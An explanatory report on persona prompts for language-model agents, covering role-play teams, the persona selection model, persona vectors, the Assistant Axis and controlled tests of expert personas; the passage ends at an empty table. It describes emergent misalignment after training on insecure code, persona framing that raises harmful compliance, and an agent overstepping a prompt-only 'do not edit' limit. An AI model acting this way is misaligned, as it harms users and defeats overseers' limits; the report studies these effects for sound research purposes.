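# Persona prompts for language-model agents: what they change and how reliably

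## What a persona prompt is and what would make it an engineering method

A persona prompt is text that tells a language model who it is, or what character, expertise or attitude to adopt. Examples are "You are a senior biologist" and "doubt everything your teammate proposes". Developers have written such lines since chat models came into general use, at first to shape single answers and more recently to steer agents, in which a model edits files, runs commands and works through a task over many steps. A persona takes almost no effort to write, which helps explain why the practice is so common. It is harder to tell whether a persona works, because the same prompt usually also includes instructions on how to do the job, and the software change that adds the persona often also gives the model new tools or a second attempt.

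### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next token is, written P(next token | all tokens so far). Tokens are words and fragments of words. Other software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. A persona prompt is part of that text, so it can affect the output only by shifting the probabilities of the tokens that come after it. The software usually picks with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different outputs, and one impressive run is weak evidence that the prompt works.

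A model trained only on a very large body of text may continue a question with more questions as easily as with an answer, so developers train it further. *CAMEL*, by Li, Hammoud and colleagues, points to two methods. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns from requests paired with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns from people's judgements of its answers. The resulting model by default continues a conversation as a helpful assistant would, and this default character is called the Assistant persona. According to one theory of this process, the persona selection model, the Assistant is one of many characters the model could play. Persona prompts are often placed in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and takes priority over the user's messages.

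An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to run a test suite. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this loop in its coding agent Claude Code as gathering context, acting, checking the result and repeating. The harness also supplies the tools, memory and limits, and it can refuse any request the model writes. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session nears the maximum, Claude Code replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, which may omit instructions the user gave only in conversation.

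A main agent can start a separate model run, called a subagent, for one job. The subagent has its own system prompt and context, often has fewer tools, and returns only its result. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes how a developer defines one in a text file. The file's header sets the tools, model, turn limit and other options, and its body becomes the system prompt. In an earlier edition, Anthropic introduced subagents as "pre-configured AI personalities". The name fits poorly, because the header has nearly twenty possible settings and perhaps one sentence of the file describes a personality.

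The other place to put a persona is an instruction file, a text file that the harness loads into an agent's context as standing instructions. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, a format that OpenAI (2025) has since handed to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. The published samples contain build commands, code style and test instructions, but no persona. The agent program OpenClaw uses a second file, SOUL.md, for the persona. According to OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, voice, stance and style belong in SOUL.md, while operating rules stay in AGENTS.md. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Most developers do not separate persona from operating rules this clearly.

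### One reviewer prompt in five parts

The running example is a short prompt for a code reviewer. A developer would paste the middle column in as a single paragraph.

| Part | Wording | Persona? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | You are a senior security engineer. | Yes |
| Attitude | Assume the code is broken. | Yes |
| Procedure | Read the latest changes, trace every outside input to the place where the program uses it, and run the tests. | No |
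| Output rule | Report each fault with its file, its line and a way to reproduce it. | No |
| Permissions | Do not edit any file. | No |

The identity line makes this an expert persona, one that assigns a profession or specialised knowledge. The attitude line also makes it an adversarial persona, because it sets the model against the work under review. A developer can use either without the other, by asking for an encouraging security engineer or for hostility with no profession named. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction, defining a persona pattern as a role to play or a characteristic to embody. The remaining three sentences would read the same with any identity or none.

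A persona can overlap with task information and procedure. "Security engineer" names a profession, but the word "security" also indicates which faults matter for the task. "Assume the code is broken" is partly a procedure if it makes the agent keep testing for longer. Anyone who tests a persona has to decide whether to count such words as part of it.

A role is prompt-only if the division of labour exists only in instructions such as "Do not edit any file", which the agent may not follow. It is an enforced role if the harness gives the reviewer no means of editing, and it would remain enforced even if the developer deleted the instruction.

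In practice, the parts are used together. The sample code reviewer that Anthropic offers users opens with one identity sentence ("You are a senior code reviewer"), followed by three steps, an eight-item checklist and a report format with three levels of urgency. Its header allows tools for reading, searching and running shell commands but leaves out the editing tools, though a shell command can still write to a file. The reviewer also runs as a subagent with a fresh context, which excludes the conversation in which the code was written. If a team installs this file and its reviews improve, the identity sentence is one of at least five possible explanations.

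### From the Persona Pattern to role-playing teams

The security reviewer appeared as a persona in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, in *A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT* (White, Fu and colleagues, 2023). The paper described sixteen reusable ways of prompting, modelled on the design patterns that programmers share. One was the Persona Pattern, which consists of two statements: act as persona X, and provide the outputs that persona X would create. The sample prompt asked ChatGPT to act as a security reviewer and then to attend to the security details of the code, so it did not rely on identity alone. White and colleagues reasoned that users may not know which details matter for a task but may know what sort of person they would ask for help. On this view a persona is shorthand for a procedure that the user cannot write down, which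 raises the question of what the identity still adds once somebody has written the procedure. The catalog already separated persona from procedure, listing sequences of steps (the Recipe pattern) and output formats (the Template pattern) as patterns of their own. Its examples came from prompts that people had posted online and from White and colleagues' own work with ChatGPT.

Within months, research groups were assigning roles to whole teams of models. Li and colleagues had two copies of gpt-3.5-turbo talk to each other, for instance one as a stock trader giving instructions and the other as a Python programmer carrying them out. The programmer's system prompt contained the line "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!", because in trials the assistant had sometimes started giving the orders. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 3*, objects that only the prompt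 kept the roles in place, which is nearly right, although the harness did end a conversation once the assistant issued an instruction. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDev*, used such pairs to simulate a small software company, with each pair discussing a stage of design, coding or testing. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists ChatDev's seven roles, from chief executive officer to tester. The chief executive's prompt, reprinted in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025), is largely a job description about policy, strategy and leadership, but each ChatDev system prompt also covered the current subtask, the tools, the rules of communication and the conditions for stopping. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, moved furthest from plain role-play. Their five roles each had a name, a profile, a goal and constraints. The product manager could also search the web and the engineer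 could execute code, the agents exchanged documents in fixed formats instead of chatting, and the engineer ran tests and revised failing code up to three times. A "role" in MetaGPT thus combines persona, tools, format and procedure, so its success or failure is little evidence of what the job title contributes. Company roles have nevertheless remained popular. *OrgAgent* (2026), for example, has a chief executive, a chief technology officer and a chief operating officer, as well as a drafter and a reviewer.

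### Five tests of a stable method

Engineers expect a method to have a known effect under conditions they can state in advance. To meet that standard, a persona prompt must pass five tests: it must outperform a fair control condition, work regardless of irrelevant changes in wording, keep working over many turns, transfer between models and versions, and set limits that hold when the agent has reason to break them.

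A control condition is a comparison run that is identical except for the element under test. Suppose a team tries the reviewer prompt on programs with known faults, and let S(p) be the average score of prompt p over many runs. The score has to charge for false alarms, or a prompt that presumes faults could win simply by reporting more of them. The gain is then

G = S(persona prompt) − S(control prompt)

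and its meaning depends entirely on the control. Against an empty prompt, G measures all five parts of the reviewer at once. A fair control keeps the procedure, the output rule and the permissions word for word and replaces only the identity and the attitude, perhaps with "This prompt concerns a security review. The repository holds the code." That filler has eleven words, like the two sentences it replaces, and it keeps the word "security", so the task information stays equal. To divide the credit between identity and attitude, the team needs four versions: both sentences, each one alone, and neither.

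Length has to match because extra text on any subject can change a model's output. It may make the task clearer or obscure it. Anthropic says that longer instruction files reduce adherence, and advises users to keep each file under 200 lines. Eleven words will seldom matter much, but some role profiles run to pages. Procedure has to match because a checklist that mentions input validation is likely to help the model find missing validation, whatever job title the prompt gives it.

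Computation is the easiest of the three to overlook. A reviewer subagent reads the code a second time, and a second reading may find faults even without a persona. The control therefore also needs a second run, with the same model, tools, turn limit, starting context and effort setting (which governs how much the model reasons before it acts). In their evaluation, Li and colleagues compared a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo with a solution that GPT-4 condensed from a two-role conversation of up to 40 messages. The two sides differed in their roles, the amount of text generated and the model that wrote the final version, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the roles.

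An attitude line might work by leading the agent to run more tests, in which case the extra computation is part of the effect. A reasonable experimenter would set the same limit on computation for both conditions and report how much each one used. Readers can then judge whether the persona made the review better or only made it use more computation.

The test of irrelevant wording concerns changes that should make no difference. White and colleagues assumed that a pattern's effect comes from its idea and that users can phrase it as they like. If they were right, "experienced application-security specialist" should do about as well as "senior security engineer", and swapping the first two sentences of the reviewer prompt should leave G roughly unchanged. If G changes sign between paraphrases, any gain the developer measured depends on the exact wording, and the next minor edit to the file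 may lose it.

Persistence matters because agents run for a long time. Persona drift is movement away from an assigned or default persona during a conversation. Long sessions allow more of it because the persona sentence becomes a shrinking share of the model's context. Placement also matters. Claude Code resends the system prompt with every request, whereas a persona the user typed into the chat may be lost the next time the conversation is summarized. A reviewer subagent that starts afresh for each job has less time to drift, but that is due to the harness rather than the persona prompt.

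A persona that works on one model or version can fail on another without anyone noticing. A subagent file in Claude Code may name its model by an alias such as "opus", which by default points to the version Anthropic currently assigns to it. A persona tuned on one version can therefore end up running on its successor without any change to the file. Anthropic also supplies an audit command that searches instruction files for, among other things, instructions written for older models. Anthropic evidently expects some instructions to become outdated, but the command is not evidence that personas in particular do.

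The last test is whether the persona keeps to its limits under pressure. A reviewer might find a one-character mistake and see that correcting it would make every test pass and finish the job. If the role is defined only by a prompt, the instruction "Do not edit any file" is the only safeguard against that edit. Anthropic's sample database analyst has a prompt that forbids changes to the data, but it also has a script that inspects each shell command before it runs and blocks any that contains a word such as INSERT or DELETE. The script is crude because it catches only the words on its list, but it works the same way whatever the model has written. If the analyst leaves the data alone only while the script is running, the harness is enforcing the limit and the persona has failed the test.

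## Theory and internal measurements: why a persona prompt changes a model

A persona sentence gives a model no new tools and no extra time. If "You are a senior security engineer" changes a review, it must do so through something the model has already learned about people who fit that description. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest account of what that is. They do not claim the idea is original, and others had discussed it since at least 2022, but they name it and gather the evidence for it.

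### Many characters, one Assistant

The account begins with pretraining, the first phase of training on existing text. People wrote most of that text or appear in it, so predicting the next token well requires some model of people. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what David wants and what he might do about it. By the end of pretraining, the model can simulate many characters, human, fictional and artificial. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined 17 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 7B and found that internal patterns for personas such as "evil" appeared early in pretraining and then stayed stable.

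Post-training, the later phase that turns the model into an assistant, selects and refines one of these characters. Each example, a request x with a response y, acts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Writing z for a candidate character,

P(z | x, y) ∝ P(z) × P(y | x, z)

so characters who would plausibly answer x with y gain weight, and the others lose it. This describes the net effect of training and is not a procedure that anybody programs. The second phase matters in its own right. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model that met text about a desired persona from the first token onwards scored 52.1% on a test of its values at the end of pretraining, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap between the two opened only after post-training.

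Even then the result is a distribution over possible Assistants, and whatever stands in the context narrows it further. A persona prompt is one such piece of context. *R²A* (2026) expresses the idea in a formula, which in simplified form reads

P(output | x, p) = Σ P(z | x, p) × P(output | x, z)

where x is the task, p is the persona prompt and the sum runs over characters z. The first factor is persona selection and the second is persona realisation, meaning how the model carries out the task as that character. The prompt p occurs only in the first factor. On this picture a persona prompt can change which character the model plays, but it cannot make the model better at playing it.

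### Why flawed code spreads to other traits

Marks and colleagues draw evidence from behaviour, generalisation from training, and measurements inside models. The behavioural evidence is mostly anecdotal. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Probably nobody trained the model to say this, and a character assembled from human writing might well say it. However, imitation of common phrases would explain the sugar example just as well.

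The generalisation evidence is stronger. Its central case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault produces bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model then gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a wider set of 48, none of which concerned programming. The persona selection model explains this by the kind of person who would slip a vulnerability into a stranger's code without being asked. Such a person might be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, and people like that also give different answers about politics or crime.

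The explanation also accounts for why the broad misalignment largely disappears when the training request explicitly asks for insecure code or presents it as material for a security course. Suppose, for illustration, that a helpful character inserts an unrequested flaw once in 1,000 tasks and a malicious one does so once in ten. Each example then multiplies the odds that the character is malicious by 100. If the user has asked for the flaw, both characters supply it nearly every time, so the example barely changes those odds. The explanation also fits the case of a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then began to state that the United States has 38 states, as though it were still the nineteenth century.

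A sceptic could object that the theory would also have fitted the opposite result. Careless programmers write far more insecure code than malicious ones, so a model that stayed well-behaved after training on insecure code would also have seemed to infer character correctly. The best answer is that the theory predicts a change from the starting point, and malice can become much more likely while remaining rare, as Betley and colleagues observed. But most of these explanations came after the results, and predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence.

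The third kind of evidence comes from activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Many traits correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers, so researchers can measure how far a response lies along a direction, or push the model's activations along it, which is called steering. In misaligned versions of GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a pattern that is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and strengthening or weakening it changed the models' misbehaviour. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could read emotion from the activations of pretrained models as well as from their post-trained versions. Both results suggest that post-training reuses patterns learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues caution that reused patterns may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case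 researchers would find them disproportionately often.

### From training to prompts

Nearly all the evidence on generalisation concerns training, which changes the model's weights, while a persona prompt does not. Applying the flawed-code result to the reviewer prompt therefore means assuming that a description in the context shifts the model's inference about character in the way training examples do, and that the same traits change together in both cases.

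Persona vectors are the main support for that assumption. Chen and colleagues, who introduced them in 2025, had a model answer questions under a system prompt asking for a trait, such as evil, and again under one asking for its opposite. The vector is the difference between the two average activations:

v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations with its opposite)

Steering a model by adding a trait's vector v to its activations produces the trait in its answers. System prompts, examples in the context and fine-tuning can all move a model along the same v, which suggests a partly shared mechanism. Prompts have more effect than steering when the two conflict. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), explicit personality wording in the prompt consistently overrode steering in another direction.

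Nadaf tested the link starting from persona prompts. He ran the same response through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations came only from the description. He used such differences to build a small set of directions before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised such answers to as much as 45.4%. Removing random directions had no effect. This is good evidence that harmful training uses something that persona prompts also activate, but it comes from one model, and the removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. The contrast between insecure and educational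 code, which is important to the theory, appeared in the first step of training but not in finished answers, where the educational versions did slightly worse.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation altogether. They measured how far each test question lay, in activation space, from the harmful training data. Fine-tuned models gave their worst answers to the nearest questions, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and harm across four models. When a system prompt told the same models to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08. They argue that if training installed a general evil character, the fine-tuned and prompted models should show similar patterns. The individual correlations under prompting ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so the near-zero average reflects the lack of a common pattern rather than harm spread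 evenly across questions. The result still shows that training and prompting are not interchangeable, so a finding about fine-tuning is a reason to test the corresponding prompt but cannot replace that test.

### What "ruthless critic" may bring with it

The theory predicts that if trait B is more common among characters with trait A than among characters in general (P(B | A) > P(B)), a prompt that names A will also make B more likely. Suppose that one character in ten is contemptuous, but half of all ruthless critics are. A developer who asks for a ruthless critic to get rigour then makes contempt five times as likely without mentioning it. The same prompt might also make the model reluctant to concede a point, or prone to finding fault where there is none. An instruction to trace every outside input asks for rigour while implying much less about character.

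Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested the prediction with prompts alone. Their models simulated users, and they changed one trait of the user, such as appetite for risk, while asking about something unrelated, such as the colour of a phone case. For each question they measured

S = distance between P(choice | high risk) and P(choice | low risk)

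where zero means that the description of risk left the colour choice alone. Across eight commercial and five open-weight models, naming a risk preference shifted unrelated choices. They then tried to stop the spread. When the prompt also stated a definite colour preference, at most 3.6% of 477 simulated settings still showed a shift above 0.15. When it stated that the user had no colour preference, between 37.7% and 76.3% still did, depending on the model. The models could report the absence of a preference correctly and go on choosing as though there were one.

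For the reviewer prompt, this suggests that "be courteous" would control tone better than "you have no particular attitude". However, on some models, a stated taste for muted colours also weakened the risk-taking the prompt was meant to produce. Qwen3-32B lost about 18% of the intended effect in one suite. A request for courtesy might likewise soften the criticism, but Ren and colleagues did not test reviewers, so this is an extrapolation.

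The imported trait can even be arbitrary. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on stories in which rival types of character, such as helpful and dismissive ones, reacted differently to the same trigger. By default, the Assistant picked up the reactions of the characters it most resembled. When a system prompt made it sarcastic, the sarcastic characters influenced it more. A single word about manner can therefore strengthen habits that the prompt never mentions.

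Human psychology is only a rough guide to which other traits change when a model is given one trait. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports trade-offs that match human psychology well. Steering a model towards openness raised its creativity but lowered its performance on structured tasks such as managing responsibilities. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that personality traits move together, but in only 46% of cases did they move in the direction predicted by a standard model of human personality, and no language model matched those predictions throughout. A developer can therefore expect a trait word to have side effects but cannot reliably predict what they will be.

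### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped where the default Assistant sits among the characters a model can play. They used three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of a model they listed 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, wrote five system prompts for each and put the same 240 questions to every role, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another model judged whether each response really took on the role. For the responses that did, they averaged the activations over all response tokens to get one vector per role. They also collected responses from the model in its ordinary state. The axis is then a subtraction:

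Assistant Axis = mean default activation − mean of the role vectors

The result is a direction that points from playing other characters towards being the default Assistant. It closely resembles the direction along which the role vectors differ most from one another. The default Assistant is almost at one end of that scale, near the evaluator, the consultant and the running example's reviewer. Ghosts, bards and leviathans are at the other end.

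Professional roles lie so close to the default that the models usually took them on while still identifying themselves as AI. When a system prompt called Qwen a debugger, it still gave its name as Qwen. It called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience, only after Lu and colleagues steered it away from the Assistant. "You are a senior security engineer" therefore probably leaves the Assistant in place and gives it a professional slant. Attitude words may move the model further, since flippant, bitter and sarcastic are among the traits least like the default.

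Lu and colleagues had Qwen play each of the 275 roles for one turn and then asked it for something harmful. Qwen complied more often the further the first turn had moved it from the Assistant, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role itself also mattered. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Drift, and a way to limit it

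To see whether the default lasts, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The target models had no system prompt. They stayed close to the Assistant in coding and writing conversations, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

The users' messages explain most of the difference. The content of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved from its previous response. Coding conversations consist largely of bounded tasks, technical questions and requests for instructions, which call for ordinary Assistant answers. Emotional disclosure, demands that the model describe its own experience and requests for a particular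 literary voice move the model away from such answers. This drift is more a response to the user's latest message than a gradual change, although each message also depends on the conversation before it.

Fifteen turns is short for a coding agent. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, took a real Claude Code session of 1,242 user turns and copied its context at 12 points. They gave these copies to 23 models and asked questions such as which programming language the model liked best, then compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler of equal length. For 17 of the 23 models, the real session lowered a score for Assistant-like answers by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. For example, a model that would normally say it has no preferences might say it prefers Python. The shift often appeared by the first point measured and did not grow steadily. These results are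 compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, because *ContextEcho* asked models about themselves, while Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding requests. Both studies tested the default Assistant. Personas that a developer assigns can also drift, and repeated tests of those personas provide separate evidence.

Lu and colleagues also tried to hold the model in place with activation capping. With h for the activations at one layer, v for the axis and τ for a chosen minimum, the rule is

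h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how Assistant-like the activations are. If this value is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to τ; otherwise it leaves the activations unchanged. The rule was applied at eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama. When prompts used a persona to extract harmful answers, it cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of general ability. In replayed conversations where the uncapped models had encouraged delusions or isolation, the capped ones suggested talking to other people.

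Capping requires access to the model's internals, so developers who use a model through an API cannot apply it. Its settings also do not carry over easily between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, recomputed the axis for Qwen in 31 languages. Similarity to the English axis, where 1 means an identical direction, ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. With the English threshold, capping would alter the model's ordinary state in all 30 other languages. If the default character varies this much within one model, a persona prompt tuned in English may well act differently in Swahili, though Yoo and colleagues did not test that.

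### How much a persona explains

Marks and colleagues ask how exhaustive their theory is, that is, whether someone who completely understood the Assistant could still be surprised by the system. At one end of the range of views they describe, the model is like an operating system that runs the character, and every goal belongs to the character. At the other end, the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. This view is popularly drawn as a monster called a shoggoth behind a smiling mask. In an intermediate view, a simple router learned in training when to switch characters. It could keep users engaged by switching whenever they seemed bored, even if no single persona had that goal.

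The evidence does not settle the matter. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message about a coin flip that would decide its next task, it chose the outcome leading to its preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The pretrained model behind it chose the two about equally often. The Assistant's preferences evidently influence text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing, which counts against the idea that a post-trained model is still a neutral simulator. The cause could equally be a hidden agent or the Assistant's traits leaking into other characters. This matters for agents because they learn much of their tool use in post-training. If longer training builds habits that belong to no character, a persona prompt will affect less of what they do. Marks and colleagues think this is possible, but their impression, which they had not tested by measurement,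 was that they had not seen the theory become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

Another objection comes from role theory. In this framework from social psychology and sociology, people behave according to roles, such as parent or colleague, that depend on the situation and on what others expect. A boy who bullies his classmates may be considerate on a sports team, and a week of kindness at school may not change his reputation there. If models imitate people, a persona that behaves well in a test may behave differently among other agents with other expectations, and a developer cannot guarantee good behavior by writing a better description. Steering or frequent resets could keep the persona fixed, but the team would then lose whatever it gains when its members adapt to each other.

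The persona selection model can account for part of this objection, because it already treats context as evidence about character. The influence of the latest message in Lu and colleagues' conversations is also what one would expect from role theory. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which instructions to debate made personas in groups of agents less stable. The analogy is limited, because a subagent that starts afresh for each job has no reputation among other agents unless the harness passes one on. The objection is strongest against treating a persona as a fixed property of a prompt file, because a persona is produced jointly by the file, the task and whoever else is writing into the context.

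### Character and competence

These measurements show which character a model is playing, not whether the persona improves its work. The quality of a security review, for example, depends on whether it finds real faults. Marks and colleagues point out that a model that states that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 may be simulating a competent character but failing at the arithmetic. A persona prompt can lead a model to use expertise it would not otherwise use, but it cannot supply expertise the model lacks. An activation vector for "biologist" looks much the same whether or not the model has the expertise.

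The measurements also cover only part of what happens inside a model. In ordinary chat responses, the directions that distinguish Lu and colleagues' roles explained between 19% and 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest probably concerns content and syntax, which would presumably include the substance of a code review. They also tested whether holding a model near its default by capping harmed its abilities, but those tests did not compare an expert persona with a plain instruction.

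A model's character can drift while its competence improves. When the models in *ContextEcho* continued the same coding task from the long session, their answers to personal questions had drifted, but their tool calls matched the required format better than before. Ding and colleagues attribute the improvement to the task information still in the context. In plain chat without tools, the same history made models break format rules and write longer responses.

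## Controlled tests of expert personas on questions and writing tasks

Researchers test whether a persona improves a model's work by giving the model the same tasks with and without the persona and scoring both sets of answers. They began with exam questions, which have an answer key, and later moved on to advice, explanations and documents, which a person or another model has to judge. Expert personas make little difference on exam questions but change responses to open-ended tasks a great deal, and some of the changes are harmful.

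### The paired comparison

In a paired design, the model attempts every task twice. For task i,

dᵢ = (score on task i with the persona) − (score on task i without it)

and the average of dᵢ over all tasks is the persona's effect. This is the gain G from the start of the report, worked out task by task. Pairing cancels out difficulty, since a hard question is equally hard in both runs. It also exposes changes that an average conceals. Suppose a persona corrects 60 answers in a set of 1,000 and spoils 55. Accuracy rises by half a percentage point, although 115 answers changed, and coin tosses could easily produce a split of 60 to 55.

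Most of these studies use an empty prompt or the model's default prompt as the control, and neither matches the persona prompt in length. The default prompt can itself be a persona. For example, Qwen2.5's default prompt calls the model Qwen and a helpful assistant, so a developer who puts an expert persona there is replacing one identity with another.

### Exam questions

An early large test shaped the later debate, but its models are old and it is now mainly of historical interest. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) gave open models 162 roles, 112 of them occupations, and asked them 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering subjects from law to physics. No role significantly improved accuracy over asking the question alone, and some lowered it. Roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer answering a law question,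 scored only about 0.4 percentage points higher than roles that did not.

Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy would rise considerably if one could pick the best role for each question. They trained classifiers to do this, but most did little better than picking a role at random. That makes sense if changing the role mostly changes the answer in arbitrary ways. With 162 attempts at a four-option question, at least one role will often produce the right answer by chance.

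In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" and found that the personas produced more variation in all seven models and on all five datasets. The effect of a persona therefore goes beyond ordinary sensitivity to wording, though it seldom matches the persona's stated expertise. A mismatched role can also do some harm. In *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA* (2025), GPT-4o mini occasionally lost accuracy on college science questions when it played an artist.

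Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested expert personas on harder questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a more difficult successor to MMLU. They concluded in their report's title that expert personas "don't improve factual accuracy".

### What a persona ought to do

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, began by asking which effects a developer should want. They reviewed 21 papers that had used personas to improve performance. Fifteen of these had tested only OpenAI models, and some had no comparison without a persona. From this literature they drew three requirements and a way to measure each. If M(p, T) is accuracy on task T with persona p, then the expertise advantage is

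Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(no persona, T)

and for an expert in the subject it should never be negative. Robustness concerns details that have nothing to do with the task, such as a name or a favourite colour:

Rob(T) = the lowest Adv(p, T) among the irrelevant personas

This should be zero. Fidelity is how closely performance follows the persona details that should affect it. A graduate should do better than someone with primary schooling, and a specialist in the subject better than a specialist in another subject. Fidelity is measured by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 when the personas rank in the expected order and −1 when that order is reversed.

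They applied these measures to nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions on facts, mathematics and logic, all with checkable answers. Some expert personas were fixed for a whole task, such as "You are an expert in physics". Others were generated for each question by Gemma 2 27B at three levels of specialisation, for instance physics, classical mechanics and elastic collisions.

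Expert personas mostly met the first requirement, as they helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with no significant losses from the tailored experts and gains on 37% of tasks at the middle level of specialisation. Gemma 2 27B lost accuracy on 22% of tasks with the narrowest experts and gained on half as many. Across all models, the two narrower levels of tailored expert produced significant average gains, but the fixed experts and the broadest tailored ones did not.

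That pattern is a reason to doubt the effect of the word "expert" itself. A persona that mentions elastic collisions gives the model an identity, but it also tells the model what the question is about. Another task used passages with deliberately altered facts and required the model to answer from the passage. Its sample persona described an expert in applying such information "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". A person would need the same instruction to solve the task, so any gain from this persona could come from the instruction alone.

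Robustness was much worse. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models personas with one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours. The worst of these personas significantly changed accuracy on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually lowering it, and the largest drops approached 30 percentage points. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

The 30-point figure calls for caution because it is the most extreme value of Rob(T), which already takes the worst of six or twelve results. The lowest of twelve noisy numbers will tend to fall below zero even if names have no effect. But adding a name or colour also lowered accuracy significantly on average in a regression across all models and tasks, so the sensitivity is real. Developers do add such details, as in MetaGPT's named roles.

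On 3% to 14% of tasks, depending on the model, every irrelevant persona, such as the name Gustavo, beat the prompt without a persona. If the experiment had compared only a mathematician persona with no persona, the researchers might well have reported a benefit of expertise.

Fidelity, the extent to which performance rises with the persona's expertise, was positive on average but very small. Each step up in education added 0.7 percentage points, each step towards the right subject added 0.2, and each step in specialisation added 0.8. On most tasks, personas of experts in the subject, in a neighbouring subject and in an unrelated one performed about equally well.

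Luz de Araujo and colleagues then tried to reduce the effect of irrelevant persona details with more prompting. They told the model that irrelevant attributes should not affect its reasoning, had it answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character, or combined the two. These methods made the two largest models more robust while preserving any benefit from expertise, but tended to make matters worse in the smaller models. Revision also weakened fidelity to the persona, probably because the model stayed close to its first answer. The simplest fix is to leave irrelevant details, such as a name or favourite colour, out of the prompt.

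*Principled Personas* tested models from 2024 on tasks that each had one right answer. Its results therefore provide little evidence about today's best systems or about writing tasks, but its requirements apply to both.

### PRISM and the split between knowledge and manner

The results may be mixed because personas help with some kinds of task and hurt with others. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) argue that the effect depends on whether a task relies more on pretraining or post-training. A model acquires facts mainly in pretraining. It learns tone, format, refusal and how to follow prompts in post-training. On their account, a persona strengthens the habits from post-training and interferes with recalling facts.

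One study tested six models with twelve personas: eight experts, such as a mathematician and a software engineer, and four behavioural types, including a critic and a safety monitor. Each persona was written in three lengths of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens. The study measured knowledge with MMLU, open-ended answers with the 80 questions of MT-Bench, and safety by how often the model refused harmful requests. The full comparison used five of the models and matched a persona to each category of task.

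| Model | MMLU accuracy, default → persona | MT-Bench score out of 10 | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
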